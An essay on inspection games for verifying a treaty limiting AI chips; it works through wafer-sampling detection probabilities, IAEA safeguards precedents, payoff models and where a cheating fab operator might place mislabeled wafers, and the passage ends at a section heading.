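# Inspection games for chip fabs: how a cheating operator would distribute mislabeled wafers, and what detection probability deters it

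## Declared fabs, mislabeled wafers and the chance of detection

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and an inspected party. The inspector wants to know whether the other side is following a rule, but has the time or money to check only some of the places where a violation could be. The inspected party decides whether to break the rule and, if so, where and by how much. Much of the work on these models developed around nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to establish that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) includes a section of game-theoretic results alongside its instructions for choosing sample sizes.

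A treaty limiting AI chips would raise much the same problem. Chip factories would declare their output, and inspectors would have to check the declarations by testing only a sample of what the factories made. How much protection the sample gives depends partly on the probability of detecting cheating, which can be calculated fairly exactly, and partly on what the inspected party stands to gain or lose.

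### What a fab makes and what it declares

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that measure 300 millimeters across in most modern fabs. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer, repeating the same pattern in a grid across the wafer. Each rectangle in the grid is a die, which becomes a finished chip after a saw cuts it out and a packaging plant mounts it. A wafer holds several dozen AI accelerators, which are large chips designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, or hundreds of the much smaller processors used in phones. Wafers move through the fab in lots, usually of 25, and the fab's software records each lot's product, the steps it has completed and any wafers that broke.

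No fab has yet had to declare its output to an international inspectorate, so the form of a declaration can only be guessed at. The natural unit is the lot. For each lot, the operator (the inspected party, either the fab's owner or the state behind it) would report the product and the number of wafers started, finished and scrapped. Some nuclear fuel plants already work in a similar way. The operator files production data on an ongoing basis in what the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls "mailbox declarations," and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates to compare the data with what is in the plant.

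The simplest way for an operator to make unreported accelerators is to run them on the declared production line and record them as something else. The operator might record a lot as phone processors when some of its wafers carry accelerators. A mislabeled wafer is one declared as a permitted product but carrying undeclared chips, and an operator that produces such wafers is a violator. Every fab loses wafers to breakage and processing faults, so an operator could also write off good accelerator wafers as faulty and send them to a packaging plant. Both methods closely resemble entries on the IAEA list of concealment methods, which includes understating production, overstating discards and replacing real items with dummies.

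A scrapped wafer that the books show as destroyed may not be there for inspectors to test. A treaty could deal with this by requiring the operator to keep scrapped wafers until inspectors release them. Those wafers would then belong to the same pool as the finished wafers, and the calculations below would cover them. Without such a rule, inspectors would learn nothing about the scrap from sampling finished wafers, however many they tested.

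### Proposals to inspect fabs

The fullest proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI built by present methods as likely to be catastrophic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since published it in conference proceedings (2026), where they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of plants that make or could make AI chips. Monitoring would begin at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until each new AI chip is installed in a declared computing cluster. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) summarizes this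 as a choice between monitoring a plant and shutting it.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring chip fabs is manageable because the industry is so concentrated. By their account, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a generation of its technology that probably only two or three plants support. They cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at a factory gate weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. They admit that the comparison is limited because a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. They leave the monitoring methods to an annex to be written later.

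They add in their notes that the same manufacturing processes also make smartphone chips, but that AI chips are easy to distinguish by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. This seems right for finished products, but the memory consists of separate dies that a packaging plant attaches later. An inspector in the fab therefore has to identify a wafer by the layout of the logic die alone.

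A year earlier, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had included fab inspection among ten ways of checking compliance. They suggested that inspectors might put an upper bound on a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines (the machines that print the patterns), and that inspectors "could look at a sample of chips, potentially midway through production," to see whether the chips had the agreed control mechanisms built in. They gave no sample size or rule for drawing the sample. The bound on output is useful against a plant that hides part of its production, but it does not help detect mislabeled wafers, because they are included in the declared total. Only a test of the wafer itself will show what is on it.

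The broader verification reports mention fabs only briefly or start later in the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating AI chips partly by monitoring fabrication plants. A 2025 version of their catalogue of mechanisms includes physical inspection of fabs, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorized. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses mainly on computations inside data centers. So does *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes six layers of checks on large-scale computing. One of its subgoals, however, is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of AI chips. A declared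 fab that falsifies its records is an obvious possible source of those chips.

### From a sample to a detection probability

In one inspection period, a hypothetical fab declares 10,000 wafers, in 400 lots of 25, all as permitted products. Of these, 100 are mislabeled. The inspectors can test 200 wafers.

To catch the violator, inspectors must first pick at least one of the 100 mislabeled wafers among their 200. The probability of this is the selection probability. The test must then identify a wafer they picked as mislabeled. The probability that it does so when the wafer tested is mislabeled is the identification probability. The detection probability is the probability that the inspection both picks and recognizes at least one mislabeled wafer. The IAEA defines all three terms the same way for nuclear items, with "defective item" in place of "mislabeled wafer".

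Assume for the moment that the test never fails, so that detection comes down to selection. Assume also that the inspectors use simple random sampling, which means that every possible set of 200 wafers has the same chance of being the one they draw, whatever lots the wafers sit in. Write N for the number of wafers, r for the number mislabeled and n for the number tested, and let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. There are C(N, n) sets that the inspectors might draw. The sets that contain no mislabeled wafer consist entirely of honest ones, of which there are N − r, so there are C(N − r, n) of these. The chance of missing everything is the ratio:

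P(miss) = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

The formula is exact but gives little feel for the answer. It helps to go through the mislabeled wafers one at a time. The inspectors leave 9,800 of the 10,000 wafers untested, so any given mislabeled wafer escapes with probability 9,800/10,000, or 0.98. If it does escape, 9,799 untested places remain among 9,999, so the next one escapes with probability 9,799/9,999, and so on down to 9,701/9,901 for the hundredth. Multiplying the hundred fractions together gives the exact result again. But all of them lie between 0.9798 and 0.98, so very little goes wrong if one treats them as equal:

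P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^r

For the illustrative fab, the exact chance of missing is 13.1 percent and the approximation gives 13.3 percent, so the detection probability is about 87 percent either way.

Detection is this likely, even though inspectors test one wafer in fifty and only one in a hundred is mislabeled, because they need to find only one mislabeled wafer. A sample of 200 will contain two on average. The result depends heavily on the size of the pool, however. If the illustrative fab made ten times as many wafers, with the same 100 mislabeled and the same 200 tests, each mislabeled wafer would escape with probability 0.998 and the detection probability would drop to about 18 percent. A violator who needs a fixed number of chips would therefore prefer to hide the mislabeled wafers in a larger fab.

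Imperfect tests lower the detection probability, but less than proportionally. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, sets out the calculation that the IAEA uses. For each possible number of defective items in the sample, the probability of drawing that number is multiplied by the probability that the test misses all of them. The sum of these products is the probability of missing the violation. When the identification probability q is the same for every mislabeled wafer, (1 − qn/N)^r is a good approximation of this sum. If the test in the illustrative fab recognizes a mislabeled wafer only half the time, each mislabeled wafer goes undiscovered with probability 0.99 instead of 0.98, and the detection probability falls from 87 percent to about 63. The drop is less than half because a sample that contains one mislabeled wafer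 often contains another, which gives the inspectors a second chance to detect the violation.

In nuclear inspections, identifying a defective item depends on how much material is missing from it. In the procedure that Bevill and colleagues describe, inspectors call an item defective when their measurement differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations of the measurement error. An empty container is easy to identify, but a few missing grams can't be distinguished from measurement error. A wafer filled with accelerators is also easy to identify, because its dies are the wrong size and in the wrong places. A competent inspector with access to the wafer would probably not mistake it for a wafer of phone processors. Perfect identification is therefore a reasonable starting assumption when the whole wafer is mislabeled, but a poor one when a violator hides a few accelerator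 dies among the declared chips.

### How many wafers to test

An inspectorate planning a visit has the problem the other way round. It knows what chance of missing a violation it is prepared to accept, usually written β, and wants to know how many wafers to test. Setting (1 − n/N)^r equal to β and solving for n gives the standard sample-size formula of nuclear safeguards:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

rounded up to a whole number. The IAEA commonly plans for one of three detection probabilities, which it labels low (20 percent), medium (50 percent) and high (90 percent). For the illustrative fab, with 100 mislabeled wafers among 10,000 and perfect identification, these targets and a more demanding one call for the following samples:

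| Target detection probability | Wafers to test, by the formula | Wafers to test, by the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 23 |
| 50% | 70 | 69 |
| 90% | 228 | 227 |
| 99% | 451 | 448 |

The formula comes from the approximation, but the resulting error is small. Krieger and Burr, working at the IAEA, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that in every case relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation gives either the same sample size or one that is smaller by one, two or three items. The same is true for the illustrative fab. Each mislabeled wafer that escapes testing leaves slightly fewer untested places for the rest. The approximation ignores this, so it overstates the chance of a miss and gives a sample size that is, if anything, slightly larger than necessary. Krieger and Burr recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive.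 An operator would probably prefer it too if testing destroyed the wafers, but the difference hardly matters for a sample in the hundreds.

In the table, raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 percent roughly doubles the number of wafers to test, and each further tenfold cut in the chance of a miss adds about another 220. A sample reaches its target detection probability only if the test is as good as the plan assumes. The IAEA warns that an inspection's actual detection probability can be lower than the planned level because it also depends on the identification probability.

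### The goal quantity

The sample-size formula requires a value for r, which the inspectors do not know. They cannot simply assume the smallest possible violation, because no sample of practical size will show that a fab is entirely clean. If only one wafer in the illustrative fab were mislabeled, testing 200 would have a 2 percent chance of finding it, and a 90 percent chance would require 9,000 tests. With ten mislabeled wafers, 200 tests would have about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one, and a 90 percent chance would still require 2,057.

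Safeguards get around this by setting in advance a goal quantity, the smallest amount of undeclared production worth having. Inspectors must be likely to catch any violation at least that large. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Dividing the goal quantity by the contents of one item gives the smallest number of items a violator would have to falsify, which is r in the formula.

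The required sample can be large when each item holds a lot of material. In a worked example with synthetic but realistic figures, Bevill and colleagues consider 500 cylinders of low-enriched uranium, each declared to hold 60 kilograms of uranium-235. The significant quantity for such uranium is 75 kilograms, so a violator needs to empty only two cylinders. With r = 2, the formula gives a sample of 342 cylinders for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the emptied ones.

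Nobody has set a goal quantity for AI chips, and there is no physical threshold to base one on, as there is for a bomb. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. A goal quantity based on that threshold would be one wafer, because a wafer carries several dozen accelerator dies and more than 16 would work even if half were faulty. Inspectors would then be back to testing 9,000 wafers out of 10,000.

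A more workable figure might be based on what other detection methods would miss. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. The illustrative fab's 100 mislabeled wafers would yield a few thousand accelerators, which falls within that uncertain range. A goal quantity of 100 wafers is therefore defensible as an illustration, but negotiators worried about smaller clusters would need a lower one, which would require larger samples.

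Converting a goal quantity into a number of items assumes that every item is worth the same. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that the IAEA formula relies on this assumption, which is generally false to some extent in practice. A later study, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treats the contents of each item as random, which makes the number of items a violator must falsify, and therefore the sample size, random too. Wafers of uniform size still differ in value because the share of working dies varies. A violator who could tell good wafers from bad before diverting them would need fewer than the average suggests, so a cautious inspectorate would set r somewhat low.

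Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's model agreement with states, which Bevill and colleagues quote, gives safeguards two aims. Inspectors should find out in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, and the risk of "early detection" should deter states from trying. Diversion counts whether the material goes into weapons or to "purposes unknown." An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* stresses the practical importance of this rule, because inspectors don't have to find out what the missing material was for. A chip treaty would need a similar clause, so that inspectors who found accelerators on a wafer declared as phone processors could establish a violation without tracing the data center they were meant for.

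"Early" is also fairly well defined. The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts, which ranges from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. A mislabeled wafer also takes time to become useful, because someone has to cut it up, package the dies with memory and install them in servers. The wafer can be tested in the fab before any of that happens.

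The IAEA expects deterrence to increase with its ability to detect violations, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable." An 87 percent chance of detection might deter one operator but not another, depending on what each would gain from the chips and lose if caught.

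## The inspection game between inspector and operator

An inspection game accounts for the stakes by giving each side a payoff for each possible outcome of an inspection. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a version for arms control treaties that needs only four numbers.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The game's two players are the fab's operator and the inspector, meaning the whole inspectorate treated as one decision-maker. The operator first decides whether to comply with the treaty and, if not, which wafers to mislabel. The inspector then chooses which wafers to test. In the illustrative fab, the number of possible 200-wafer samples the inspector could draw has 425 digits.

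The inspector chooses which wafers to test knowing only the declaration, which would look the same whether or not the operator was cheating. The operator knows how many wafers the inspector can test and how the test works, but not which wafers the inspector will pick. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, so the game can be analyzed as if both moved at once.

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) formalizes the same structure for nuclear plants. The operator takes an action that the inspector cannot observe. The inspector then receives a measurement whose probabilities depend on that action, and decides whether to raise an alarm. In a nuclear plant this decision can be difficult, because a small discrepancy might be only measurement error. In a fab where the test is always correct, finding a single mislabeled wafer proves a violation,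 so the inspector only has to choose which wafers to test.

The game can end in three ways, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff to the inspector | Payoff to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The operator complies | 0 | 0 |
| The operator violates and the inspector detects it | −a | −b |
| The operator violates and the inspector misses it | −c | +d |

The numbers a, b, c and d are all positive, and a is smaller than c. Each side's payoffs are measured relative to compliance, which is set at zero. For the illustrative fab, d is the value to the operator of making a few thousand undeclared accelerators without being caught. The penalty b is the operator's loss from being caught, minus the value of anything it keeps. The loss would include sanctions, the chips themselves and whatever the operator had received for signing the treaty.

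Avenhaus gives the inspector a negative payoff for catching a cheat because the inspector's highest priority is to deter violations, and a detected violation is one it failed to deter. Avenhaus and Zamir call detected diversion a "failure of safeguards" and mention that some models rank it below a false alarm for the inspector. Under a chip treaty, finding a mislabeled wafer would show the other governments that a signatory was willing to cheat, and they would have to respond without knowing whether earlier wafers had already left the fab. An undetected violation is worse still, because the violator has the chips and nobody responds, so a is smaller than c.

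The sign of *a* also affects what the inspector wants. An inspector that profited from every cheat it caught would prefer some cheating to none. Some real inspectors, such as those who check train tickets, are in roughly this position.

### Why some passengers don't pay

In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that the ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus uses the case to ask how often a transport company should check its passengers. Let f be the fare, b the fine for traveling without a ticket and e the cost of checking one passenger, with both f and e smaller than b. Each cell below gives the company's payoff first and the passenger's second:

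| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | f − e, −f | b − e, −b |
| Company doesn't check | f, −f | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing what it does. If the company always checks, passengers buy tickets, because the fare is less than the fine. But if all passengers buy tickets, the company wastes e on each check and would do better to stop. Passengers then have no reason to buy tickets, and once they stop buying them, the company can collect b − e from each one it checks, so it starts checking again. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, uses this circular pattern of preferences to explain why inspection games need randomness.

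An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. No fixed pair of actions in the fare game is an equilibrium, but a pair of mixed strategies is. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The right probabilities are those that leave the other side indifferent, since a side that strictly preferred one action would always take it and the cycle would start again. A passenger who pays loses f. One who dodges loses b whenever the company checks, so the two are equally good when

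probability of a check = f/b

For the company, a check costs e and brings in b if the passenger is dodging. Checking and not checking are equally good when

share of passengers who dodge = e/b

In an invented example, the fare is 3 euros, the fine for dodging it is 60 euros, and each check costs the company 1.50 euros. The company checks 5 percent of passengers, and 2.5 percent of all passengers dodge the fare. A dodger has a 5 percent chance of being fined 60 euros, so dodging costs 3 euros on average, the same as the fare. The company spends 7.5 cents per passenger on checks and collects the same amount in fines. Some passengers cheat even though both sides are playing as well as they can. If nobody cheated, the company would save money by stopping the checks.

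Avenhaus says the actual figures for Munich approximately satisfied the formula for the probability of a check. According to the model, the fines should therefore have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they covered only half. He suggests two reasons. Habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before they can start work, so the checks are not really random. The inspectors also take too little account of differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel. An operator that could tell from the inspectors' habits which wafers they were likely to pick would have the same advantage as a fare dodger who recognizes an inspector before the check begins.

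The treaty game doesn't have to end with some operators cheating. Avenhaus leaves the cost of inspections out of the payoffs, so an inspector facing an honest operator gains nothing by not inspecting. If the detection probability is above a threshold that depends on b and d, the operator complies, the inspector keeps inspecting, and neither gains by changing. Below the threshold, the operator always cheats. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, find the same all-or-nothing behavior in their games where inspectors check items without false alarms. In those games the operator mixes cheating with compliance only when the detection probability is exactly at the threshold. They write that this still lacks an intuitive explanation, though in the simple game the reason seems to be that inspecting costs the inspector nothing. False alarms bring the cycle back because they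 make inspecting an honest operator a loss for the inspector.

### Whether heavier penalties reduce cheating

The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that in many cases a heavier penalty would not reduce cheating. He contrasted deciding whether to take an umbrella, which does not affect the chance of rain, with deciding whether to speed, when the police respond to how much people speed. He calls treating an opponent like the weather "the Robinson Crusoe fallacy." In a game with no equilibrium in fixed actions, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's equilibrium strategy but not the first player's. A heavier penalty therefore reduces how often the police enforce the law and has no effect on how often people break it.

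In the fare game, doubling the fine to 120 euros halves the checks to 2.5 percent, as Tsebelis would predict. The share of dodgers also halves, from 2.5 percent to 1.25, but only because the company keeps the fine, so doubling it changes the company's payoffs as well as the passengers'. If the fines went to the city and the company got a fixed reward for each dodger it caught, the share of dodgers would be e divided by the reward, and the fine would affect only the number of checks.

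The same calculation can be done for a chip treaty by adding an inspection cost e to Avenhaus's payoffs. As before, β is the probability that an inspection misses a violation. If the operator has cheated, an inspection reduces the inspector's loss from c to a with probability 1 − β. It is worth its cost only if cheating is likely enough, and the inspector is indifferent when

probability of cheating = e / ((c − a)(1 − β))

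Neither b nor d appears in this formula. Suppose, for illustration, that the inspector loses 100 units from an undetected violation, 20 from a detected one and 1 from an inspection. With an 87 percent detection probability, the operator cheats about 1.4 percent of the time. Provided that regular inspection would be enough to deter the operator, a heavier penalty doesn't change this figure and only lets the inspector visit less often.

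This result depends on an inspector that pays for each visit and can decide to make fewer visits. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, a body like the IAEA usually has its number of inspections fixed by international agreement and a set budget, and it does not weigh cost against benefit each time. Such an inspectorate would not respond to heavier penalties by inspecting less, so the penalties could still push an operator from cheating into complying. But if heavy penalties seemed to be working, the governments that pay for the inspections might well cut the budget after a few years, and Tsebelis's argument would then apply to them.

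Tsebelis's claim has also been tested in the laboratory. In the experiment reported in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), 196 people played an inspection game for money. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the design in detail. The participants, in Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one of them and could pay 5 points to check whether that person had stolen, earning 10 points if so.

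The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the light penalty and the other with the heavy one, which made it possible to separate the effect of the penalty from that of experience. In equilibrium, the theft rate is the cost of a check divided by the reward, or 50 percent, whatever the penalty. The inspection rate is the gain from theft divided by the penalty, which falls from 83 percent to 20 when the penalty rises. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rates observed in the 15 rounds at each penalty:

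| | Equilibrium | Light penalty first | Heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors responded to the penalty, as Tsebelis argued, but much less than the theory predicts. Judging by the midpoints of these ranges, inspection fell by 10 to 17 percentage points instead of the predicted 63. Theft fell by about 20 points in both experiments, although the theory predicts no change.

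Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap to limits on people's reasoning. They simulated players who remembered how often their opponents had stolen or inspected and chose the better response. Without errors, the simulated players' average behavior came close to the equilibrium. When about half of each decision was random noise, their behavior resembled that of the people in Leipzig. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment because, as they acknowledge, its results depend on the kind of noise they chose. Rauhut's own analysis showed that people learn slowly in this game, so 30 rounds may have been too few for them to approach the equilibrium.

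It is unclear how much of this carries over to a chip treaty. The laboratory inspectors earned a reward for each thief they caught, which makes them more like the Munich transport company than like an inspectorate that loses *a* when it detects a violation. A government planning to mislabel wafers would also have analysts and months to think, so it might behave more as the theory predicts than volunteers in a computer room did. It would probably also face the same inspectorate year after year. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected that Tsebelis should have modeled a repeated game instead of a single encounter. This objection seems at least as strong for a fab that inspectors visit every month as for a speeding driver. The experiments give some reason to think heavier penalties would help, but little basis for estimating how much.

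### Is it an insult to assume that a signatory might cheat?

All of these models allow for a state breaking a treaty it has signed. According to Avenhaus, arms control officials, administrators and political scientists have often objected that a state that has ratified an agreement should not be modeled as a potential violator.

One answer is that the assumption doesn't single out any state. Avenhaus and Krieger quote Grümm's 1983 comparison of nuclear safeguards to airport security, which has to assume that any handbag might contain something forbidden, "without any suspicion against a particular passenger." The comparison works as long as everyone is screened in the same way. A chip treaty might cover only a few advanced fabs in a few countries, and an operator whose fab got twice as many visits as its competitor's would probably feel singled out.

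Avenhaus's own reply is that, by the definition of an equilibrium, showing that a state will comply when inspectors visit requires showing that it would not gain by doing something else, so one has to work out what it would get by cheating. A model that ruled out cheating from the start could not show that inspections have any effect, or that a state was complying because compliance was in its interest. A signatory in good standing would presumably like the other parties to believe the latter. I think this adequately answers the logical objection, though officials may still prefer to keep the word "violator" out of the documents they send to governments.

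### How the field developed

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the history of these models into three phases. In the first, from about 1961 to 1968, most of the work concerned a ban on nuclear tests. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the early studies. In 1962, Dresher published what was probably the first true inspection game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than occasions to use them. Work in this phase focused more on strategy than on errors in the data.

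The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave inspectors the new task of checking quantities of nuclear material, which they did mainly through material accountancy. The amount in a plant at the start of a period, plus what came in and minus what went out, should equal the amount there at the end. Because every measurement has error, the two figures rarely match, and inspectors have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. From 1968 to about 1985, modelers therefore added statistical decision theory to their games.

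A fab could keep similar accounts for its wafers, and they would be more accurate because wafers can be counted. The number of wafers started should equal the total number finished, scrapped and still in process. But the accounts would balance even if some wafers were mislabeled, so they can't replace testing.

The third phase began around 1985. New treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons raised more varied problems, as did the perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. By the time the handbook survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) appeared, the field had spread to auditing, insurance and environmental control. Nuclear safeguards remain by far the most developed application, and Avenhaus and Krieger say that other treaties have made less use than they should of models for timing inspections.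 A chip treaty would borrow methods that have been used in practice mostly in the nuclear industry.

### Separating how to cheat from whether to cheat

According to Avenhaus and Krieger, payoffs played little or no part in the early work. They became necessary when inspectorates wanted to know whether inspections would make a state comply. Payoffs are very hard to estimate, since nobody can say with confidence what a few thousand undeclared accelerators are worth to a government, or how much it would be hurt by sanctions that other governments have not yet agreed on. But a large part of the game can be solved without these numbers.

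Suppose the operator has already decided to cheat. Its expected payoff is −b times the probability of detection plus d times the probability of a miss, and the inspector's is worked out in the same way:

operator: −b(1 − β) + dβ = (b + d)β − b

inspector: −a(1 − β) − cβ = −a − (c − a)β

The operator's payoff rises as β rises, and the inspector's falls because c is larger than a. This holds for any values of the four parameters that satisfy the conditions above. An operator that is going to cheat therefore wants the plan with the lowest detection probability, and the inspector wants the sampling method that makes that probability as high as possible. This part of the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and the detection probability itself can be used as the payoff.

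The decision whether to cheat is a separate game. The operator uses the detection probability from the contest to calculate its expected payoff from cheating, then compares that with the zero it would get by complying. This game is not zero-sum, since both sides do better when the operator complies than when the inspector catches a violation.

Avenhaus and Zamir use this separation to solve a game in which an operator needs to divert a fixed amount of nuclear material over several accounting periods and gains nothing from diverting less and nothing extra from diverting more. For a given false-alarm rate, a zero-sum game determines how the operator spreads the diversion over the periods and which statistical test the inspector uses. A second game determines how likely the operator is to divert at all and what false-alarm rate the inspector accepts. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership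 Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) work backward through the operator's decisions. For each inspection procedure, they find the violation most likely to escape detection, then check whether the operator would prefer it to compliance.

Statisticians can therefore design an inspectorate's sampling plan without judging anyone's motives, but deciding what detection probability is high enough still requires such a judgment. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the IAEA over states with different incentives to cheat. Choosing a target detection probability for one state means assuming something about its payoffs, and no single target can fit several states that stand to gain and lose different amounts. When administrators tried to set one anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

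The separation works most simply when every successful violation is worth the same, as in the illustrative fab if the operator needs exactly 100 mislabeled wafers. If 200 would be worth more than 100, the analyst has to solve the contest over detection for each size of violation, and the operator then chooses the size with the best expected payoff. When Avenhaus and Okada reduce a game with many stages to one with a single detection probability, they also assume that the payoffs do not depend on when the alarm comes. But an operator that could use its first accelerators before inspectors found the last ones would care about when it was detected as well as how likely detection was.

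Simple random sampling is a mixed strategy in which every possible sample is equally likely. In the illustrative fab, with a test that never fails, it gives the inspector an 87 percent detection probability wherever the operator puts the 100 mislabeled wafers. If the operator scatters them at random over the 10,000 places, the detection probability is also 87 percent whichever 200 wafers the inspector tests. Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form an equilibrium. If the inspector instead always tested wafers from the same positions in a lot, an operator that learned the rule could put all the mislabeled wafers in other positions, and the detection probability would be zero.

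## Few lots or many: where to put the mislabeled wafers

An operator mislabeling 100 of the illustrative fab's wafers could fill four lots with them, put one in each of 100 lots, or do something in between. This choice does not affect the detection probability if the inspectors pick their 200 wafers by simple random sampling, but it can matter a great deal if they use another method. The calculations below assume that a mislabeled wafer carries only undeclared chips, so testing one always reveals the mislabeling.

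### Why placement doesn't matter under simple random sampling

If r of N wafers are mislabeled and n are tested at random, the chance of missing every mislabeled wafer is C(N − r, n) / C(N, n). This depends on how many wafers the operator mislabels but not on which ones. Mislabeling four full lots of 25 leaves 9,900 of 10,000 wafers correctly labeled, and so does mislabeling one wafer in each of 100 lots. Choosing a placement at random does not help the operator either, because every placement has the same chance of going undetected.

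Now suppose the operator picks its wafers at random, with every set of r equally likely, and the inspector tests any n wafers it likes. The violation escapes only if all r mislabeled wafers fall among the N − n that the inspector leaves alone, which has probability C(N − n, r) / C(N, r). Written out in factorials, both ratios are equal to

(N − r)! (N − n)! / (N! (N − n − r)!)

Swapping n and r leaves this expression unchanged. In the illustrative fab, an inspector that samples at random therefore has at most a 13.1 percent chance of missing the mislabeled wafers, wherever the operator puts them. An operator that scatters them at random has at least a 13.1 percent chance of escaping detection, whichever wafers the inspector samples. The two plans are therefore an equilibrium, and no method of choosing 200 wafers can guarantee a detection probability above 86.9 percent.

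Placement makes no difference in nuclear inspections of this kind either. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) consider a pond holding 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each containing about 2 kilograms of plutonium. A violator that needs 8 kilograms can get it by emptying four. If the inspectors' instruments always recognize an empty assembly, the detection probability depends on the size of the pond, the number of measurements and the number of emptied assemblies, but not on which ones the violator chose. Krieger and colleagues also thought that the order in which inspectors used different instruments could affect the result. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) simulated the inspections in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, found that the order made no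 difference, and traced the discrepancy to a counting error in the earlier formula.

The inspector doesn't need to know how many wafers the operator has mislabeled to decide how to choose wafers for testing, since the argument works for every r. The number only affects how many wafers to test. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) has a similar result for detecting attacks on a network. Within certain limits on both sides' resources, an equilibrium inspection plan against one attack is also an equilibrium plan against several at once.

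Search theorists have studied similar games in which one player hides objects in boxes and the other opens them. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) covers the case of a single object and boxes that all take equally long to search. By symmetry, the hider should choose each box with equal probability, even if the searcher sometimes overlooks the object, as long as the chance of overlooking it is the same in every box. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) extends the problem to several objects. If each box can hold only one object and all boxes cost the same to open, both players choose at random among all their strategies. The searcher in that game has to find every object, whereas an inspector needs to find only one mislabeled wafer, but the symmetry is the same.

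Lidbetter and Lin also show that opening boxes at random is no longer the best plan if a box can hold several balls and the searcher removes one each time it opens the box. With two balls and two boxes, a searcher that always picks at random among the boxes that might still contain a ball needs 2.75 openings on average when both balls are in the same box. The best plan needs 2.67 on average, wherever the balls are. In a fab, each wafer is a box that can hold one violation, and a lot is a box that can hold up to 25, so the equilibrium above depends on the inspector drawing individual wafers.

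The operator's equilibrium strategy is harder to carry out than it may seem. A random scatter of 100 wafers over 400 lots would reach about 89 lots, and about ten of those would contain two or more of the wafers. An employee asked to scatter them might well avoid putting two in the same lot because that looks less random. An inspector who tests whole lots could exploit this small mistake, since the wafers would be spread over more lots.

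### Whole lots, or one wafer from each

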